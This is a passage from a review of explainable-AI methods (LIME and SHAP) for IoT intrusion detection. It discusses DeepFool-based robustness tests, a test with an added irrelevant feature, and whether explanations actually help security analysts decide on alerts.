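Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared LIME with SHAP on three datasets and four kinds of classifier, including an LSTM. SHAP's explanations were sparser in eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. They then used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest input change needed to flip the prediction. SHAP's top-ranked features overlapped more than LIME's with the features DeepFool changed, and they take this as evidence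 that SHAP finds the features that matter. But DeepFool follows the network's gradients, so the test favours rankings that resemble gradients.

In Munilla and Khammas's study, LIME kept more of its top ten features after the attack, yet Kalakoti and colleagues found it the most sensitive to changes in the input. The first study counted which features stayed in the top ten, while the second measured how far the scores moved. If Munilla and Khammas used LIME's default version for tables, its bins would also help keep the top ten stable, because a small change rarely moves a feature into another bin. This stability is an advantage if the model's reasons have stayed the same, but when the prediction has just flipped, an explanation that hardly changes may have missed the reason.

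In another test, Munilla and Khammas added an irrelevant feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME ranked that feature near the top, while SHAP mostly kept the original features at the top. This is evidence against LIME unless the classifiers had learned to use the added feature.

### Whether explanations help analysts decide

Kalakoti and colleagues measured how well LIME's explanations agreed with analysts, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations improve analysts' work. The analysts named their five features for alerts in general, and the researchers did not test whether anyone handled alerts better after seeing LIME's output.

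The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to factors outside the explanation method. Explanations often come in a separate tool, use features that don't correspond to the concepts analysts work with, or slow down a live investigation. Even with a correct coefficient for "backward subflow packets", an analyst may not know what to check next. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a framework meant to match explanations to analysts' knowledge. The survey also describes a system that gives a language model details of the network protocol and the context of an event. Analysts rated its explanations as more accurate and more useful than those of a baseline model, but these ratings don't measure whether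 the explanations improved their decisions.

Analysts can also misread LIME's numbers. Nadeem and colleagues interpreted low weights for every feature as a sign that LIME had little confidence in the prediction given its surroundings. An analyst might instead conclude from the same weights that similar flows would get the same label.

A direct test would give analysts the same alerts with and without LIME's explanations and record their errors and how long they took. Some of the alerts should be false alarms, because a list of plausible features could persuade an analyst to accept one as real.
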